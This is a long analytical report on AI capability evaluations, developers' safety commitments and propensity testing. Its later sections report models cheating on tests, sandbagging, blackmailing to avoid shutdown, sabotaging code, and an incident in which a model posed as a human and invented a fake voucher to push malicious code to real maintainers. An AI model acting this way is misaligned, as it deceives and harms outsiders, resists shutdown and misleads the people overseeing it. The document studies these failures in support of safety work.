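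AISI found that asking the models was not a reliable way to detect cheating. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The institute reads its test records by hand before publishing, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its results. This review takes time, though, and the institute expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

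On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) reported a test that cheating had ruined. It was trying to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The answer depended on what to do with the runs in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
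| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It is hard to say which treatment is fairest. A model that extracts the hidden answer has not shown that it can write the software, but it might have been able to if it had tried. It has also shown some skill at gaining access it shouldn't have, which is a different dangerous capability.

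METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That is a sensible approach when the main test fails, but it would work badly for a model that broke the trend.

### Models that hold back

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, makes it look less capable. Researchers have produced sandbagging in experiments, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see whether testers could spot it.

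One team trained five models. Two of them sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The other three were normal apart from odd habits meant to confuse investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models, and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. They identified one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly classified all three normal models as sandbagging. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

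When the investigators trained each sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, it regained its full ability. The training also improved some of the normal models, so it was a poor way to tell the two groups apart. But a tester who only wants to know how capable a model is can apply the training and measure again.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-based sandbagging may be easier to defeat than sandbagging a model reasons its way into. All the sandbagging models came from one base model, and the tests had clear right answers. Barnett and Thiergart had already identified a harder limit in 2024. Testers need correct answers to train on, and they won't have them for an ability beyond any human's, such as finding a new type of software flaw.

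Research on detection is at an early stage. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that methods for reading deception from a model's internal activity work differently across models and carry over badly to new types of deception. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that a model could hold back effort on safety work, such as a security review, which capability thresholds don't address. Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably catch today's models if they sandbagged, so for now these problems are mainly a reason to develop better methods. Models' ability to recognise tests is a more immediate problem for behavioural tests.

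### Tests that no longer measure anything

Some tests have become too easy. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Amin Karbasi, a chief AI scientist at Cisco, said there was "a crisis in benchmarking". This is a particular problem for thresholds, because a developer who argues that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to show a test that the model fails. If all the tests are too easy, the developer has no evidence either way about the next level up.

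Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said his firm had a request for a harder version of a hacking benchmark that would use serious unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be afterwards. They mention a study of models trained to sound warm, whose error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The errors included unsafe medical advice and support for conspiracy theories, yet the warm models scored about the same as the originals on benchmarks.

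Capability tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. Multiple-choice questions can exaggerate ability because models find shortcuts to the answer, while a small budget or poor tools can hide it. A developer therefore can't add a safety margin on the assumption that all the errors lie on one side.

### Days instead of weeks

Testers could reduce many of these problems with more time and access, but in 2026 they were getting less of both. Some told Axios that they had only days with a new model, where they once had weeks. They often shared a single connection to it with other testing groups, and the developer limited how many requests it would accept. Under these conditions, a team reaches the request limit before it can run many attempts or long ones, which would most strengthen a negative result.

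In AISI's March tests, an attempt using up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, 300 attempts at one task would cost around $3,000, but the three million attempts needed to bring the upper bound on the success rate to one in a million would cost $30 million. Nobody is likely to pay that for a single task, so testers can't rule out rare successes by repetition alone.

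Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to companies sharing their models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. For example, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said that it changed no conclusions because of the review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

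### What imperfect tests have caught

Defenders of capability testing can accept nearly all of this and still point out that the tests keep finding possible dangers. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release. OpenAI did the same with its next generation, according to its *GPT-5.6 system card*, which treats all three models in the family as High capability in both biology and hacking.

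Tests have also tracked the direction of progress well. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models went from completing apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5 percent to more than 40 percent. When progress sped up in 2026, AISI reported that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend for hacking, and it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice for defenders.

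Bova's mathematics partly supports the defenders. Even the weaker set of tests eventually caught about 92 percent of crossings, as long as the testers kept testing at every level of danger. Running a mediocre test on every model may be more useful than running an excellent one once.

But all these examples are positive findings, which tests establish best. The decision to release a model with lighter safeguards usually depends on a negative finding, and OpenAI made both kinds for GPT-5.6. It treated the models as dangerous in hacking and biology and added protections, so a mistake there would mostly have cost it money. It also concluded that none of them reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the area where METR could not get a reliable measurement of Sol. If that conclusion was wrong, a list of what the tests caught would not include the error.

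## Have the if-then commitments held as thresholds were reached?

The first real test came in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It judged that it could no longer make a good enough case that the model would be of little use to a novice trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. It hadn't shown that the model was dangerous either, but it turned on its ASL-3 safeguards and released the model with them on May 22.

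The commitment worked that time, and Anthropic treated doubt as enough to trigger it. Anthropic added filters and access controls like those it had planned in 2024, and it tightened its security. One security measure limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which slows the theft of anything as large as a model's weights.

Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days before the release. Previously, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the people its security had to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat involved many people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak would cause more easily than a theft. That is plausible, but the edit alone doesn't show whether Anthropic thought the standard was too strict or couldn't meet it. Karnofsky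 says some staff had thought they were supposed to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time they had.

Karnofsky is more positive about the policy's effect on jailbreak resistance. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant without something like the policy, because the work involved so many teams. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the live product and keep them cheap to run. Others dealt with customers whom the filters blocked by mistake, and with partners who sold the models on their own platforms. Most of these people had other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to help. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

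A gap in Anthropic's safeguard classifiers also went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post that reads the company's report from a security angle. Anthropic disclosed the gap and retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

### A trial with 153 novices

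After May 2025, the obvious question was whether AI models really helped novices. Hong and colleagues (2026) reported the best experiment on this so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use only the internet or a group that could also use AI models. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

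Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core set of tasks (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the others, and it fell just short of significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

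The trial's main weakness is that very few participants finished. With four successes against five, the data are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by about ten percentage points or raising it by about seven, which would have doubled it. Tarn, the imaginary company whose threshold was a doubling, could not have used this trial to rule one out.

The results were also out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026, because companies had released newer models.

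### The grey zone

Also in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic activated the safeguards, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He mentioned a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were about to appear, probably this one. He calls this situation the "grey zone", where a company can't make a good case that the risk is low or convince others that it is high. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 illustrates this, because it is too wide to prove either safety or danger.

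The people who designed if-then commitments in 2023 hoped that a single threshold could serve two purposes. A model should reach it early enough that the company stops before causing serious harm, but late enough that the evidence can persuade governments to make every developer stop. These two points may be years apart, with a grey zone between them. If a company pauses at the first point, its rivals may think it is raising a false alarm and carry on, but if it waits for the second, it may already be selling a dangerous model.

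This does much more damage to demanding commitments than to easy ones. Anthropic could add filters in 2025 without convincing anybody else, because they cost it some money and annoyed some customers. At the next levels, staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model could greatly accelerate AI research or substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

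He says this distorted the company's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result. He was close enough to know about the pressure, but his own calls are among those in question.

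Putting the burden of proof on the seller is an old way to handle uncertain evidence. A drug company, for example, can't sell a product until it shows that the product is safe. Karnofsky would like governments to treat AI in roughly this way, but he objects to one company accepting the burden while its competitors don't. Uncertain evidence is therefore a fairly good reason to prefer strict rules that bind every company over strict promises by one.

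### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026. The main differences from the version it replaced, as they stood by July, were these:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or deployment | No general promise to pause; Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |
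| Security against state-level thieves | A company commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Chemical and biological safeguards already in place | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| If AI could replace an entry-level researcher | Make a case that the company has dealt with the risks | No such threshold |
| Plans for future safeguards | Sets of requirements for higher levels | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that aren't hard commitments |
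| Public assessment of risk | Reports on particular models | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

The policy gives competition as the main reason. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Williams and Freund identify a second reason, Karnofsky's point about perverse incentives. Anthropic also found that a specific list of controls for future models was "overly rigid", because nobody could know in advance what would work.

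Anthropic's retreat was smaller on paper than it looked, because its old promise was already conditional. Its first policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on course to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception in October 2024. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing one of its thresholds without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic also put serious effort into persuading the US government to act. Before the retreat, Anthropic began with strict requirements that it could relax because of competitors. It now begins with looser ones that it will tighten in certain circumstances.

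Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes two circumstances in which the company still promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The promises therefore apply only when Anthropic is far ahead or knows a great deal about its rivals' safety work. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions are met.

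The later versions mostly refined the rewrite. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that Anthropic could pause even when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

### The case against the rewrite

Williams and Freund initially thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Pausing is expensive for a company, which makes it a believable signal that the company is worried. They doubt that a Risk Report which calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead would cause the same alarm.

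They also describe a loss of trust. Many people had believed that Anthropic was bound to pause, and the company failed to correct them, so they have less reason to rely on its new promises. The extent of the damage is hard to measure. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement on Anthropic's risk-taking in November, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety publishes the newsletter and led the statement, and the signatories' complaints went beyond one policy document.

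Another objection is that Anthropic sets the goals in its Roadmap, judges whether it has met them, and decides what to remove from the public version of its reports. In April, about five weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither shows much about whether the company is safer. Building the jailbreak-finding system, which it finished in October, was a harder goal with a measurable result. The Roadmap therefore has some substance, but readers have to judge each goal for themselves.

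METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's first report did not adequately support its argument that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. The risk may still have been very low, but Anthropic had presented such arguments as part of its replacement for the old promise.

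Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Karnofsky replies that he hopes others do copy the new policy, because he doesn't believe such a document would make any frontier company pause for long. He expects outsiders to compare the companies' reports and shame the lazy ones. That could work on a company that publishes reports, but it would do little about one that weakens its commitments without publishing any.

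Williams and Freund were moderately in favour of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. They set out three choices for a company that thinks pausing would leave it too far behind. It could pause as promised, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the third because the second would tempt the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They had also always doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they argued that a company that justifies its decision by pointing to competition ought to campaign hard for regulation, and that Anthropic's efforts seemed to fall short of what that reasoning required.

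A more radical criticism is that all these policies begin too late. Its supporters propose "retroactive" if-then commitments. They imagine a rule, written in 2020, to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share their developers' aims. They argue that models have since done these things or come close, so developers should act as if they had signed the rule and pause at least until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed. They consider it enough that a model looks potentially dangerous, even if it hasn't clearly crossed the line.

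The argument for retroactive commitments is useful against the habit of redefining danger as whatever capability comes next. But no company agreed to the rule, and whoever writes it now already knows which thresholds the models have crossed. It is also hard to tell whether a company changed a threshold because it learned something or because it was backing away from a commitment. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic turned its self-replication threshold for ASL-3 into a checkpoint that would lead only to more tests and faster preparation, because it had decided that such abilities didn't call for ASL-3 protection. Anthropic may well have been right, but a supporter of retroactive commitments would say that companies always find such a reason.

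### The threshold that arrived in November

The biggest test of the new policy so far concerns AI research. The old policy's higher threshold for AI research was a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and version 3.0 kept this as its only AI-research threshold. In July 2026, version 3.4 narrowed the definition so that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the point at which AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, and that this had been difficult to define.

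The August Risk Report covered a date one week later. Zinner reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026) disagreed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from METR's public findings and Anthropic's definition that progress had already passed it.

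This case also falls in the grey zone. Outsiders can't settle the argument because much of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

When Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, Zinner found no announcement on the company's news or policy pages, only the amended filing for its share sale. The old policy would probably have required a pause, since Anthropic did not have security that could keep out a state. The new policy instead requires measures such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour in the logs. It also requires an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and leaves out important information. Neither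 of the two promises to delay is likely to apply, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead of OpenAI and Google and would struggle to show that all its competitors have contained the risk.

Karnofsky had argued that a company would be more honest about its models if honesty didn't force it to stop. Nine months after removing that consequence, Anthropic declared a threshold met based on a forecast, which gives his argument some support. His critics can reply that the declaration was easy because so little followed from it. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on whether anyone outside the company acts on the declaration.

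### What rivals may do about rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on what its competitors do. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

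Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is less specific. In it, the company describes its protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others do the same. It doesn't name an event that would trigger a change or promise to announce a change.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three to check, because it commits OpenAI to an announcement. But its requirement to stay safer than the rival is weaker than it sounds. If every careful company may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, the least careful one sets the standard. Anthropic's new clauses mostly commit it to raising its safeguards when competitors raise theirs. The industry therefore has rules for raising and lowering safeguards together, but none that requires any company to move first.

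These clauses also complicate the worry about imitation. Both came before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so neither company copied it, but after Anthropic's wider escape clause of October 2024. That clause may have made others like it more respectable, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Holding models back without a rule

Anthropic's most conspicuous act of restraint was its decision not to offer Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026, to the public. That decision had nothing to do with its thresholds. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that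 they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

No written threshold required Anthropic to withhold its best model over its hacking ability. The version of the policy then in force had taken effect five days earlier and contained no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. The policy before version 3.0 had listed cyber operations only as an ability to watch. Version 3.0, which came out about six weeks before the decision, removed the references to them altogether. Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic no longer thought such attacks likely to cause a catastrophe.

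OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for hacking, so a model like this would have been subject to a written rule under their frameworks. Anthropic made a cautious decision without such a rule. That reflects well on the people who made it, but outsiders have no rule to hold the company to next time.

The delay Amodei announced on November 30 had a similar basis. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's misuse classifiers had not reached the standard it thought more capable models needed. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. The delay is close to what the abandoned commitment would have required, at least for release, because Anthropic is holding back the model while it improves the safeguards. It is far short of a pause in development.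 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slowing it enough to get through the dangerous period.

Amodei hopes such examples will draw other companies into a "Race to the Top", because recruits and customers will favour careful developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this sort of pressure works but objects that Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence in order to exert it. He considers even the "top" woefully inadequate.

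A six-week delay is a real disadvantage for a company whose rivals release models every few weeks. But Anthropic decides how long the delay lasts, and Amodei said it could be extended "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He also proposed that new legislation could let the federal testing centre, CAISSI, determine when a pause is warranted. A developer could then no longer remove the requirement by publishing a new version of its policy.

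## Does testing what a model can do miss how it tends to behave?

Most of the release decisions described so far depended on what a model could do or how well its safeguards worked. Critics object that two models with the same abilities can carry very different risks, because one may stop when finishing a job would mean harming somebody, while the other looks for a way to continue. This difference hardly matters when a person reads every answer before acting on it, but it matters much more when a model works alone, as models now do for up to 34 hours in some hacking tests.

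A well-behaved model can still be dangerous if it is highly capable. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of findings about Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as both the best-aligned Anthropic had released and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A lapse by a model with exceptional hacking skills does more damage, its methods are harder for people to follow, and people have less reason to supervise it closely because it gets more done on its own.

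### Why testers start with ability

The usual reply is that a model that cannot do a dangerous thing is safe whatever its inclinations. Testing ability first is also more cautious. Testers who assume the worst about a model's users and aims, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed, don't have to establish whether the model is well behaved, which is much harder than establishing what it can do.

The reply no longer holds once models pass the thresholds, as OpenAI's have in hacking. Once a developer has conceded that a model can do the harm, whether harm occurs depends on the safeguards and the model's behaviour. But most of the safeguards that developers add at a threshold are meant to stop dishonest users. They are loosest for verified customers, government testers and the developer's own staff, and when the user is honest, the main remaining concern is how the model behaves.

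Thresholds also miss harms that need no rare skill. Any recent model can write a misleading email or invent a false name, and neither ability would count towards a threshold for hacking or weapons. In July 2026, during a capability test, a model wrote a misleading email to a real person and invented a false name.

### The UK AISI incident

In one UK AISI exercise, the internet was connected and the developers' hacking filters were off. On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within about an hour. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a review found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in ten of the 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 across nine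 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the simulated network. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, explains that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. After permitted methods failed, the model tried to reach its target through a public software project whose maintainers were not part of the exercise. It offered them malicious code and posed as a human in its emails. When an outside developer warned that the code was dangerous, the model invented another person to vouch for the code. A human maintainer refused to approve it, and the model was still trying when it ran out of tokens.

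That run failed by the test's own measure because the model never got the data. A table of scores would have shown only that the model couldn't solve the exercise.

The faulty instructions explain only part of this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that ten of Mythos 5's runs had them, and that in seven of those the model tried to attack the part of the network it had been told to leave alone. But UK AISI found that in some runs an agent acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, and the institute hadn't told them not to because it hadn't thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it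 had left behind.

The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. It says that the models did not break out of anything, since the testers had given them internet access, and that the public cannot get the models in that configuration. The incident therefore gives little indication of how often customers would see such behaviour, but it is good evidence that a model already on sale could behave in a way its developer's tests had not revealed.

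### How testers look for bad behaviour

Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. There had been milder signs. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes a section of the model's June system card on 886 sessions of everyday use inside the company, in which the model skipped easy checks, presented guesses as facts and bypassed safety restrictions without considering why they were there.

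The most common test of propensity is a simulated scenario that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. In 2025, researchers found that models from several developers would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) added four more failures, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four models as coding assistants in an imaginary AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In a later round, the AI Security Institute tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent, Opus 4.6 3 percent and Opus 4.7 0 percent.

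Writing such scenarios by hand is slow, so testers increasingly use one AI model to audit another. In Petri, an open-source tool for this, the auditing model makes up the reply from every website or program the tested model tries to use, so the tested model can attempt an attack without affecting real systems.

Testers can also examine how a model reached its decision. The simplest way is to read its chain of thought. They can also interrupt a run to ask the model what it thinks is happening, or rewind the run, change one detail and continue it many times to see whether that detail mattered. A few tools translate a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic relies most on the model's written reasoning and answers, though both may be incomplete, and it warns that the best of the internal tools can produce made-up descriptions. In another Mythos 5 incident, these tools gave weak evidence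 that the model was less sure of its situation than its words implied.

### What the replays found

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the incident was mostly a misunderstanding, which clearer instructions might prevent. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

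An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. Järviniemi's team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 clues that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about its situation.

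With about four clues, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six often continued it in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

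Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated, for bad reasons. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI planted as a target, though many human programmers keep such files. It reasoned that the exercise must have a solution and that this must be it, which assumes the conclusion. It cited the project's fit with the exercise's theme, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. Sometimes it took the year, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial.

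Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 invalid reasons of this kind, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated and the model could therefore go on. Mythos 5 gave them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task. They say the evidence for this cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

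Anthropic found the same pattern in its own incidents. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library while working on a different exercise, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model single pieces of evidence from that run, and the copies took 79 percent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so about 1 percent of the time. Anthropic had first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models kept calling the internet a simulation. It now regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

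The experiments also showed that timing strongly affected the model's behavior. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic replayed the UK incident from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time. The rate fell to 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might get hurt. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the record made clear that the developers were real. In the software-library incident, a reminder of the rules stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but 40 percent of the time if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

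These are replays with simulated tools, and Järviniemi's versions begin with the attack already in progress, so they measure a model's willingness to stop an attack better than its willingness to start one. The replays are still strong evidence against the simplest propensity test, asking a model what it would do, because Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the maintainer and then attack that person anyway.

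### Are the newer models better behaved?

To see whether the incident was a one-off, the institute used Petri to run eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model could try to reach its target through someone who was not part of the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
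| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, apparently for opposite reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it couldn't see a practical way to carry out the attack. This fits the capability-first argument, but the protection may not last. Across OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may partly explain rises like this.

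Mythos 5.1 is the clearest example of the critics' point. It came out three months after Mythos 5, and nothing suggests that it is less capable, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in only one run out of 300. Both models would fall on the same side of a threshold for hacking ability.

Anthropic tentatively credits the improvement to changes in its training. It found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate. UK AISI points out that Anthropic's newer models also mention much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason, so the institute cannot tell how much of the improvement is real.

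Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse in a test, because it may attack an outsider it thinks is imaginary more readily than it would attack a real one. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent is hard to interpret. But models sometimes think a real situation is fake. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model has stated that nothing is real.

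Both explanations may be partly right. Anthropic has the better evidence on cause because it changed the training and measured a difference, though in biased reasoning rather than attacks. The institute's caution is the safer guide for a release decision, since a developer needs to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

### Why a clean result proves little

Even a model that doesn't suspect it is being tested can behave well in one test and badly in another. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built, the only way to solve the task was to break the rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved roughly 30 percent of the time. In UK AISI's exercises, the rate was 1 percent for Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two tests count different acts, but someone who saw only Anthropic's results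 would form a very different opinion of Mythos 5.1 from someone who saw only UK AISI's.

Small samples are another weakness. Opus 5.5's rate of zero comes from 300 runs, so by the 3/n rule its true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. The uncertainty is larger than that because the runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records for incidents like its own and found four serious cases, all of which it already knew about.

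More runs of the same tests would not necessarily have helped, however. Mythos 5 misbehaved most of the time once it was in an exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted way to win, a combination Anthropic had never tested. Capability testers have a simpler job here because they can tell the model exactly what to attempt.

### Would any of this stop a release?

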